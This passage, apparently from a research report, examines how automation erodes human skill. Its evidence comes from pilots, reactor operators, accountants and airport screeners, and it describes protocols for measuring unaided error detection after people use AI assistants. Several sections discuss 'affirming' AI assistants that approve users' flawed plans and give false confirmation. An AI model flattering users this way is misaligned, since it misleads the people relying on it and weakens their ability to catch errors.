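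Skill may also affect practice. Some pilots told Ebbatson that hand flying was a "catch 22" because they risked straying off course if they did it and losing the skill if they didn't. Weaker pilots therefore have a reason to leave the autopilot on. That would produce a link between practice and skill even if practice had no effect.

Comparing short-haul with long-haul pilots reduces this problem, because pilots' routes largely determine how often they land. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 pilots fly a simulated approach by hand, using the basic instruments. They chose the pilots at random, so confident pilots could not volunteer. All of the pilots flew for one European airline, according to the companion paper *Stirring the Pot*.

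Haslbeck and Hoermann tested captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, which helps to separate the effect of practice from that of seniority. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and a pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or the time since flight school.

That separation was needed because Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had tested only long-haul captains and short-haul first officers in an earlier comparison, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*.

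| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The gap in the last row fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ .07), but the captains' typical deviations from the ideal path were more than twice as large, a clear difference. The captains had over four times as much experience and a fifth as many recent landings. They were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from lack of practice.

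### A recommendation without measurements

By 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, had found that pilots were making more errors when flying manually. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a non-binding safety alert, encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when their workload was low and to emphasize manual flying in training.

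Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand or whether they did so more often since the alert. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it.

The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Two analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in those. None of the nine specified how much simulator time new pilots should spend flying by hand. Tests could also fail to reveal poor hand-flying skills. One pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most candidates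 turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid a graded error.

Asking pilots how much they practice would not have filled the gap. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic maneuvers without automation. 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but according to the auditors, the pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the official standard of 4.

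The FAA also adopted a binding rule in 2013, with compliance due by 2019. It requires simulator training in manually flown arrivals and departures, stall recovery, and handling the loss of reliable airspeed. In Casner and colleagues' study, losing reliable airspeed led nearly all the pilots close to a stall.

### Rules that count landings and shifts

Under an older rule, as Gan and Gan describe it, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days to serve.

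This minimum seems too low to maintain hand-flying skills. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' study averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90 days, more than three times the American minimum. A quarter of them still strayed outside the limits. The rule also doesn't make pilots practice skills that an ordinary landing doesn't require. Casner and colleagues' pilots had flown 623 hours on average in the past year, but the computer had done the navigating.

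Reactor operators must practice much more. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, an operator at a US nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to keep active status. That is 56 to 60 hours, or about a ninth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming, including a complete tour of the plant and shift handovers. At research and other non-power reactors, the minimums are four hours per quarter and six supervised hours to return.

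These requirements were still in force in July 2026, and the section was last amended in December 2024. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed what it calls its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades. Power Magazine reports that the proposal is meant to modernize Parts 50 and 52 of the regulations, but the shift requirement is in Part 55.

A shift counts under the Code of Federal Regulations if the operator fills a crew position that requires a license. Most shifts pass without a serious fault, so an operator could meet the minimum every quarter without ever diagnosing one. But Gan and Gan note that every operator must also pass an operating test each year and practice specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Reactor operators therefore have to rehearse rare problems, while the 90-day rule for pilots covers only routine work.

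### Accountants who had no such rule

Accountants have no comparable duty to practice what their software does for them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants whom the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied in 2018. The accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

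Forgetting how to do a task and failing to spot an error in it are different but related problems. An accountant who no longer knows how to calculate a figure by hand has little basis for judging whether the software calculated it correctly. The accountants' loss of skill also fits Mengelkoch and colleagues' finding that memory for procedures fades faster than physical skill.

The accountants had gone much longer without practice than the people in most studies of AI assistance. Any who joined after the firm adopted the system may never have learned the tasks.

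### Does a practice rule preserve skill?

There is good evidence from several groups of pilots that people who have practiced recently perform better. The largest study chose its pilots at random and compared fleets whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. However, all of these studies tested each pilot only once. Ebbatson himself suggests following pilots as they move from less automated aircraft to highly automated ones, which would show whether their scores fall.

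The evidence that a rule preserves skill is much weaker. None of these studies compared people subject to a practice rule with similar people who were not. A national rule applies to the whole profession at once, which leaves no comparison group. Reactor operators also have simulators, annual tests and supervised retraining, so even if their skills hold up, the shift minimum may not be the reason. The accountants are a poor comparison for either profession because they differ in their training, their work and how long they relied on automation.

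An airline could find out more by requiring a randomly chosen half of its pilots to fly one extra approach by hand each month, then testing everyone in the simulator. Nuclear plants could test operators before and after the 40 supervised hours required when they miss their quarterly minimum. That would show whether their performance improved with retraining, though not whether the minimum had kept it from declining.

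A rule for users of AI assistants would also have to specify the kind of practice. A pilot who misjudges a landing finds out within seconds, but the shop manager may never learn that she approved a bad plan. If her employer required her to review five plans each quarter without the assistant, and she then asked an affirming assistant whether her verdicts were right, she would get the practice but also the false confirmation. Reviewing plans with known errors would give her reliable feedback, as planted images of weapons do for airport baggage screeners.

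## Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Airport screeners search X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs, but they rarely encounter a real one. They therefore get little practice at finding threats and seldom learn whether they have missed any. To address this, many airports use software that adds images of weapons to some of the X-rays. Planting known errors in documents or code could give people who use AI assistants similar practice and feedback, although a planted error is harder to remove from a document than from a screen.

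### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage search. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate roughly quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016).

Experts are also more likely to miss targets that are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic over nine months. They also had experts read the same cases in a test where half the mammograms showed cancer. The table gives the results, as reported in *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. It also includes a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super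 Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* and a video surveillance simulation from Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*.

| Task | Missed when more common | Missed when rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (half with cancer, or ordinary workload) | 12% | 30% |
| Baggage game (items appearing over 1% or under 0.15% of the time) | 8% | 73% |
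| Video surveillance (25 or 2 threats in two hours) | 25% | 45% |

The clinic and the test differed in more than how often cancer appeared, so rarity may not explain the whole gap between 12% and 30%.

The effect also appears when people check documents. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when these are rare. In *You shall not pass* (2020), people comparing faces with ID photos made more errors on whichever was rarer, mismatches or matches. Someone who mostly reviews bad work may therefore reject too much good work.

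### A shift in criterion

The prevalence effect is mainly a change in people's criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they object. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and could be due to chance. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the true average may be lower.

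The rule for β implies that some reluctance to object is sensible when errors are rare, but attention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which was also associated with navigation errors among the airline pilots.

Feedback after every case increases the shift in criterion. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An affirming assistant's approval could raise the manager's criterion in much the same way, although none of these experiments involved an assistant.

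Telling users how often an AI makes errors may not be enough to stop their readiness to flag errors from shifting with the rate they encounter. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, had 71 professional screeners inspect bags for an hour on two occasions. Threats appeared in half the images on one occasion and in one in eight on the other. The screeners knew these rates in advance, but their criterion for calling a bag a threat still shifted over about the first 20 minutes as they experienced each rate.

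The experiment also revealed a problem with d′. By the usual formula, screeners appeared to have a higher d′ when threats were rare, although they were also working faster. Buser considers a real improvement implausible. A better explanation is that people's impressions of bags with threats vary more than their impressions of harmless bags, contrary to the assumption behind d′. An alternative measure, dₐ, allows for the difference:

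dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s, which Buser estimated at 0.65, is the spread of impressions of harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats. Suppose a screener becomes more reluctant to flag bags, and her hit rate falls from 80% to 58% while her false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 2.3%. Her d′ rises from 1.8 to 2.2, but her dₐ stays at about 1.8. A study that repeats a test with seeded errors should therefore keep the share of flawed cases constant, or a change in criterion could look like a change in ability.

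### How threat image projection works

The idea of planting targets is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The airport version is called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how it works:

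1. The software selects a prerecorded X-ray of a weapon and a position for it in the image of a real passenger's bag.
2. It merges the two images, adjusting color and brightness to suit the materials that overlap.
3. The screener inspects the result like any other image and decides whether the bag needs a search.
4. A message immediately tells her that she has found or missed a projected threat.
5. The software records her response.

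Airports typically project fake threats onto 1% to 4% of baggage images. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. Unlike the annual test for reactor operators, projection tests screeners during their normal work and without warning.

Planting threats also gives screeners practice with feedback and makes threats seem more common. These benefits complicate the measurement, because a screener who sees planted guns every day may be more willing to report a gun than one who never does. Her score measures how well she detects threats while the planting continues, and she might miss more if it stopped.

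### Does planting threats improve detection?

The best evidence that planted targets help comes from students searching for letters. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare T or O among similar letters, with and without extra images that always contained a target. They scored only the ordinary images. In the last of four experiments, 81 students found 74.4% of the targets when the extra images were included and 68.7% when they were not. False alarms stayed below 2%.

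Planting images helped even without feedback, which suggests that it works mainly by making targets seem more common. Students who received feedback on the planted images scored higher overall (75.1% versus 68.0%). But their advantage was not significantly smaller in the part of the experiment with no planted images, so the two groups may have differed in ability from the start.

False alarms were too rare for Becker and colleagues to calculate d′, so they could not show directly that sensitivity improved. Eye tracking in another of their experiments offers some support for an improvement, because students failed to look at 12.5% of targets with planting and 17.8% without it. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped,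 and they also increased false alarms. Part of the benefit of planting is therefore probably a greater willingness to report a target.

The students also saw planted images more often than screeners do. These made up a quarter of the sequence in the last experiment, compared with at most one in 25 images at a typical airport. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each case. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so planted cases might still help someone who works alone.

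Field evidence is thin. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) set out a trial for the Federal Aviation Administration at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila to test whether projection improved and maintained the detection of bombs. Twenty years later, GAO, the US government's audit office, was still recommending that airports submit complete projection results for national analysis. Becker and colleagues cite a report that detection rose at airports with projection compared with airports without it, but note that the system's performance data are classified.

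The largest public dataset covers 728 screeners at a European airport, who were shown 1.2 million planted threats over four years. Buser found that their hit rate rose, but the study had no comparison group. Part of the rise may have come from screeners learning to recognize the images, and Buser recommends replacing some of the images regularly. In a four-month study at an international airport, screeners found more planted threats over time but also sent more bags for a manual search, as people do when they lower their criterion for reporting a threat.

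There is better evidence that projection works as a test. The European airport also ran 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79.5% of these, and those who scored higher on planted threats were more likely to catch them.

A trial of whether projection improves detection would have to measure detection with covert tests, because screeners who never see planted threats have no score on them. It would need about 1,100 covert tests in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 75%, and the airport ran barely more than that in four years.

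### From bags to documents and code

An employer could plant a faulty comparison in a pricing plan or a bug in a proposed code change, then tell the reviewer whether she missed it right after she makes her decision. Switching the assistant off for those reviews would test how well she finds errors on her own.

A tester could instead plant errors in the assistant's answers, for example by having it approve a plan known to be flawed. That would test for complacency and automation bias.

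Office workers also judge far fewer cases than screeners do. Screeners at the airport Buser studied encountered an average of 345 planted threats every six months. At the same rate (2.9%), a manager who reviews ten plans a week would encounter only seven or eight planted plans in that time. Buser estimates that a minimally reliable score for one person requires about 100 planted items. If the manager's employer added 100 flawed plans to the 260 she normally reviews in six months, more than a quarter of the plans she reviewed would be fake, and she would learn to expect errors far more often than they occur in real work.

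### Errors that nobody plants

Planting targets seems to help people find only the kinds that testers plant. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, all the planted images contained one letter, and students became no better at finding the other. In the last experiment, 80% of the planted images contained one letter and 20% contained the other.

| Letter | Found without planting | Found with planting |
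|---|---|---|
| In 80% of planted images | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| In 20% of planted images | 66.9% | 69.9% (not a significant rise) |

Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared more often in the planted images. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees planted arithmetic mistakes might check the sums and overlook a bad comparison. However, the letters had no features in common, and planting might generalize better among similar errors.

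This is a particular problem for studying affirming assistants, because the errors they are most likely to keep a user from catching are ones the user already believes. A tester can't easily plant a mistake in the manager's own plan without her noticing. The tester could instead use one of her old plans that later results have shown to be flawed, if she no longer remembers it.

### Recognizing the plants

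People may also learn to recognize planted cases by their artificial features. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their airport. By these ratings, 24% of such images had visible flaws, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The share was 34% when images with unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, were also counted.

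These flaws inflated scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had another 83 screeners search the same images. Weapons lying at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but without that clue the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. Projecting weapons into sparsely filled bags had a larger effect, and detection was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left those images out. Planted errors in a document could likewise inflate detection scores if they were more obvious than natural ones or written in a different style.

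Some airports avoid visible flaws by showing a complete image of a different bag that already contains a weapon. This works only if the screener can't compare the image with the real bag. Similarly, a manager who knows her colleagues' projects might recognize an invented pricing plan as a fake.

### Trust and cleaning up

Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer that fails on purpose. This warning applies most directly to errors planted in an assistant's answers, which might lead users to ignore its good corrections along with its bad advice. Errors planted in the work under review are less risky because they give users no reason to doubt the assistant. Baggage screeners have said that threat image projection makes their job more engaging, according to the report that Becker and colleagues cite.

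A screener doesn't need to guess whether a gun is real or planted, because she should report it either way. A code reviewer should likewise reject a planted bug as she would a real one, and learn only afterwards that it was a test. If she could mark a bug as a suspected plant instead of rejecting it, she might dismiss a real one.

A gun projected onto an X-ray image exists only on the screen, so missing it lets no weapon onto a plane. But a planted bug can end up in a product, and a false figure in a report can spread to other documents before anyone removes it. Testers should therefore plant errors in a copy, keep a list of them and prevent anyone from releasing that copy. They should also tell the reviewer promptly when she misses an error, or she may remember it as correct and repeat it in her own plans.

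## Two proposed protocols for measuring unaided detection over time

Seeded errors give testers cases with known answers, but measuring a change in skill also requires a comparison group and a schedule of tests. Two papers from September 2026 propose ways to provide both. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes an experiment in which individuals practice checking claims, with or without an assistant, and take an unaided test a week or two later. Gan and Gan describe a workplace trial in which teams receive an automated checker at different times and take repeated tests with it turned off.

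### What an assistant adds now and what it changes later

Trattner defines two quantities. The epistemic transfer effect (ETE) is the difference in delayed unaided accuracy between people who practiced in one way and people who practiced in another. The tool-removal cost (TRC) is the difference that access to the assistant makes to accuracy soon after practice. In slightly simplified symbols,

ETE(c, k) = E[Y_delay(c) − Y_delay(k)]

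TRC(c) = E[Y_now(c, with tool) − Y_now(c, without tool)]

Here Y is 1 if a person judges a claim correctly and 0 if not, c and k are two kinds of practice, and E is the average over people and claims.

If managers who have practiced with an assistant judge 90% of new plans correctly with it and 70% without it, their TRC is 20 percentage points. Despite its name, the TRC doesn't show that they have lost anything, because managers who had never used the assistant before might also score 90% with it and 70% without it. Trattner makes the same point and keeps the name only for continuity.

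An ETE depends on how long after practice the test takes place, how closely the new claims resemble the practiced ones, which other resources people may use, and what tests they took in between. Two studies that differ on any of these could get different results without contradicting each other.

### Four kinds of practice

Everyone first takes an unaided test. The experimenter then randomly assigns each person to one of four conditions.

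| Condition | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Answer first | See the assistant's verdict and explanation, then judge the claim |
| Evidence first | See the evidence and judge the claim, then see the same verdict and explanation |
| Active practice | Check similar claims without AI |
| No additional practice | Spend the same amount of time on something unrelated |

After practice, people in the two AI conditions judge new claims, with the assistant available for a random selection of them. This gives the TRC. Everyone returns 7 to 14 days later to judge more new claims with the assistant and any equivalent switched off, which gives the ETE. Different people get the same sets of claims at different stages, so that an unusually hard set isn't mistaken for a loss of skill.

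An earlier study by Trattner and collaborators shows why access to the assistant should be random. In that study, 552 American adults practiced on ten health claims and then took a test. People in the AI conditions had the assistant for the first four test claims but not for the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. Some of that fall could have come from tiredness, since the unaided claims always came last.

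The immediate test can also affect the delayed one, because it gives people more practice and, in the AI conditions, more advice. Trattner suggests randomly excusing some people in every condition from the immediate test and calculating the ETE from their delayed scores.

### When the same tool looks neutral and helpful

In Trattner's hypothetical example, delayed accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after active practice and 60% after no additional practice. The TRC is 20 points.

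| AI practice compared with | ETE | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Active practice | 0 points | The tool helps while it is on, and people do equally well later |
| No additional practice | +10 points | The tool helps while it is on, and people do better later |

Trattner calls the first pattern "verification on loan". In this example, people who used the assistant learned as much as people who practiced alone, though the name could suggest that they learned nothing from using it.

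The right comparison depends on what the assistant replaces. If the shop manager would otherwise have checked her plans herself, the comparison with active practice better measures how much the assistant harms her error detection. If she would not have checked them, the comparison with no additional practice matters more.

Neither comparison shows whether anyone lost a skill. If all three groups had scored 70% on an equally hard test at the start, the group without practice would have lost 10 points and the assistant would have helped its users keep their skill. If all three had started at 60%, the other two groups would have improved.

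### Showing that a difference is close to zero

A difference that is not statistically significant could still be large, so Trattner asks experimenters to set an equivalence margin in advance, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They may call two groups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to +3 would qualify, but one from −8 to +8 would be inconclusive.

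In the health-claims study, 474 people returned after a median of eight days. The odds of a correct judgment were 0.79 times as high in the evidence-first group as in the answer-first group (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). If the answer-first group had been right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would have been right about 65% of the time. The data don't establish a difference between the groups, but they don't show that the groups were about equal either, because the test for equivalence within 5 points was inconclusive.

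Narrower margins require larger studies. In *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a follow-up paper, Trattner estimates that a margin of 2 points would take about 530 people per condition and a margin of 1 point about 2,100, assuming a test of 18 claims and a true difference of zero. By the same formula, a margin of 5 points would take about 85 people per condition. If a fifth of participants failed to return, a study with four conditions and a 2-point margin would need to recruit about 2,650 people.

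### A similar experiment on fact-checking

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) came closest to running this full protocol, in an experiment with 961 Americans. Their paper, *Althea*, shares its name with their fact-checking system. One group received the system's verdict with its sources, much like Trattner's answer-first condition. Another explored the evidence with the system's guidance. A third searched for evidence without the system, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, the participants who returned judged five new claims without the system.

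| Practice | Accuracy right after practice | Accuracy on new claims after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| System's verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Compared with unrelated news, the ETE was −0.6 points for the system's verdict and −2.7 for guided exploration. Churina and colleagues describe the three groups as statistically indistinguishable, but they did not show that the groups were equivalent. Judging by the test statistics, the 90% interval for the verdict's −0.6-point difference runs from about −7 to +6 points, which is too wide to show equivalence within a 5-point margin.

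People who did their own searching scored 16 points higher than the verdict group and 18 points higher than the guided group. However, the researchers recruited this group later rather than assigning people to all four groups at random. Only 45.8% of this group returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and the most capable or motivated people may have been the most likely to return.

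Dropout alone probably can't explain the gap. If the search group had returned at the same rate as the news group, the extra returners would have needed to average about 28% to bring the group down to the news group's 61.4%, and random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. Other differences between the groups are harder to rule out. People who had practiced searching online might have searched again during a test they took at home, which is why Trattner wants researchers to state the permitted resources and check for prohibited help.

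### Testing whether people learn from their own checks

An ETE shows that one group did better than another but not why. The follow-up paper proposes a way to test one explanation, that people learn mainly from the checks they make themselves. In one of its examples, someone claims that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. A participant can copy the assistant's correct verdict that the evidence is insufficient, but not the answer to the harder question of what change to the trial would alter that verdict.

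In this experiment, some people would only have to give a verdict, while others would have to answer the harder question, which requires checking the evidence. The assistant would give everyone the same correct verdicts, but some people in each group would be told that it was always right and others that it made mistakes at a stated rate. If people learn only from their own checks, doubt about the assistant should improve later judgment only in the first group, whose members could have copied its verdicts without checking.

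Trattner's simulations suggest that doubt would raise accuracy after 90 days by a median of 2.4 points, but the theory's assumptions rule out a negative effect. The theory also assumes that everyone receives a correct, independent explanation after each claim, which users of an affirming assistant would often lack.

### Introducing a checker team by team

Gan and Gan's stepped-wedge trial would follow teams doing a recurring task, such as reviewing software changes, as each received an automated checker in a randomized order. Researchers would test each team before the checker arrived and repeatedly afterwards, with the checker off, on new cases containing deliberately planted errors. They would also record how much each team relied on the checker, practiced without it and trained.

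A second randomization would give some teams extra training. If the checker weakens people's skills by taking away practice, training that replaces the practice should prevent the decline. If skills decline just as much with effective training, something else is probably responsible.

The usual analysis of stepped-wedge trials is badly suited to gradual skill loss because it assumes that a new tool has its full effect immediately and that the effect stays constant. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, showed that if the effect changes over time, the analysis produces a weighted sum of the effects in each period, and some weights can be negative.

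Consider a trial with six start dates in which half the variation in teams' average scores comes from lasting differences between teams. The formula then gives these weights:

| Periods since the tool arrived | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

If the checker had no effect for three periods and then lowered unaided detection by 10 points, the analysis would show a gain of about 2 points. As with staggered adoption in the Chinese schools, this error comes from comparing teams that have just received the checker with teams that have had it for a long time.

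Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each length of use, but effects after long use are hard to measure because few teams reach that point before the trial ends. In *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025) calculated that a trial with six start dates would need about 100 people in each group and period to detect a very small effect in the first period of use, and nearly 800 to detect one in the sixth. For estimating the average effect over the whole trial, extra measurements before the rollout helped substantially, but extra measurements at the end helped little.

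Another problem is that suppliers update AI assistants. An update in June would affect every team that had the assistant, however long the team had used it. Lee (2024) found in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that an analysis designed for effects that depend on length of use can get the direction of the effect wrong if the effects depend on the date instead, and vice versa. A trial of skill loss should therefore use the same version of the assistant throughout, if possible.

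### Adding a person's skill to a tool's

Gan and Gan measure detection by d′² so that they can add the contributions of a person and a tool. Suppose a reviewer and a checker each give a case a suspicion score. For sound cases, each score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For flawed cases, the reviewer's score averages d₁ and the checker's averages d₂, which are their separate values of d′.

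The best way to combine the scores is to multiply the reviewer's by d₁ and the checker's by d₂, then add them. The combined score is then d₁² + d₂² higher on average for flawed cases than for sound ones. If the two make independent mistakes, its variance is also d₁² + d₂². Dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation gives

combined d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²), so combined d′² = d₁² + d₂²

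A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a checker with a d′ of 1.5 would together have a d′ of 2.5, the square root of 2² + 1.5².

Testing people with and without the checker shows how much the people and the checker each contribute. In Gan and Gan's main illustration, reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound cases in every test.

| Who checks | Errors found | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without task-specific training | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
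| Trained reviewers alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Trained reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

The reviewers' training and practice account for 2.46 of the total (2.71 − 0.25), and the checker adds 6.25 (8.96 − 2.71). Researchers can also score the checker alone. If its d′² is 6.25 but it adds only 4 when reviewers use it, either it picks up much the same things as they do or they are not using its advice well, for example because they defer to it even when they know better.

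The addition works only if the checker provides independent evidence. An affirming assistant mostly repeats the user's opinion, so the two tend to be wrong about the same cases. When people submit plans they already believe in, an assistant that approves all of them has a d′ of 0 and adds nothing to their ability to detect errors.

### How much skill survives from one test to the next

In Gan and Gan's model, a person keeps a constant share of their skill each period and adds to it through practice and training:

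next skill = q × current skill + what practice and training add

Skill here means unaided d′² above that of an untrained person, and q is its survival rate, the fraction that remains after a period without practice. If a reviewer's skill falls from 2.46 to 2.09 in a month without practice, her monthly survival rate is 85%. Researchers would estimate q from repeated tests with a regression that predicts each score from the previous one and from recorded practice and training. If the tests are a year apart, the regression gives the yearly rate. A yearly rate of 54% is equivalent to about 95% a month, because 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

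Regression to the mean makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. If half the variation in people's first scores is luck, a true survival rate of 90% will look like 45%. Gan and Gan recommend splitting each test into two halves and using one half to correct for luck in the other. Being lucky on one half doesn't make someone more likely to be lucky on the other, so only real differences in skill should appear in both.

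The estimate can also be too high. Someone who regularly practices in ways that nobody records will keep scoring well, and the regression will count the effect of this practice as lasting skill.

### How large a test needs to be

A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would measure the d′ of the trained reviewers above with a standard error of about 0.25. The standard error of d′² would be about 0.8, so a measured value of 2.71 would be consistent with true values from about 1.1 to 4.3. The modeled loss in d′² over one period without practice is only 0.37, which would lower the share of errors found from 50% to about 45%. That drop is far too small to detect reliably in one person's scores.

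Averaging over many people helps. By a rough calculation, detecting a loss of 0.37 would take about 70 people who each judged 200 cases before the loss and 200 after it, or 28,000 judgments. Comparing them with a control group would take about 140 people in each group. The loss would be easier to detect after six periods without practice, when it would be about 1.5 and fewer than ten people might be enough. These calculations assume that everyone loses the same amount.

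Adding sound cases is often more useful than adding flawed ones. Someone with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags only about five of 100 sound cases, so a few lucky or unlucky judgments change her d′ substantially. Increasing the number of sound cases from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* gives an example with only 14 flawed and 14 sound cases, in which the standard error is 0.50.

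The alternative measure dₐ, which Buser used for airport screeners, needs many cases too, because researchers must also estimate how much more people's impressions vary for flawed cases than for sound ones. In simulations in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, studies with 100 people and 64 trials found differences that didn't exist more often than the intended 5% of the time.

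### A better checker and a weaker reserve

In Gan and Gan's simulation, a better checker leaves an organization less prepared for the checker's failure. The full results cover three organizations whose checkers fail after working without interruption for a long time.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
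| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker gives up practice even though it knows that skills fade and bears all the consequences of missed errors. Over a long run in which the checkers sometimes fail, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the least informative checker. While the checkers are failing, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other organization.

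These results depend on several assumptions:

- The three checkers have d′ values of 1.5, 2.5 and 4 on their own.
- People's skill provides independent evidence, so a better checker makes that skill less valuable while it works.
- The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, in long spells, and staff know when it has failed.
- Errors are equally common whether or not the checker works.
- Retraining starts as soon as the checker fails and takes effect in the next period.

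The organizations are also assumed to know how good their checkers are, which is doubtful when the checker is an affirming assistant. The shop manager's assistant is right about four plans in five. If her employer took that record as evidence of skill and cut back on practice, it would weaken its staff without gaining a useful checker. Testing the assistant alone on seeded errors would expose the mistake.

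If new training takes longer to have an effect, an organization needs a larger reserve of skill. Suppose it always needs a skill level of at least 1, keeps 90% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. Starting at 1, it would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 while it waited. To stay at 1 or above, it must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37

In the simulation, keeping such a reserve raises total costs by about 15% if the organization with the best checker must be able to find at least half of all errors without it. Accepting more false alarms during a failure is a cheaper but partial remedy. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors that organization finds at first from 21.5% to 50.6%, without making anyone more skilled.

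### What each protocol can and cannot show

| | Trattner | Gan and Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | People who practice without AI, and people who don't practice | Teams still waiting for the checker |
| Exposure to the tool | A set amount of practice | Continuing use at work |
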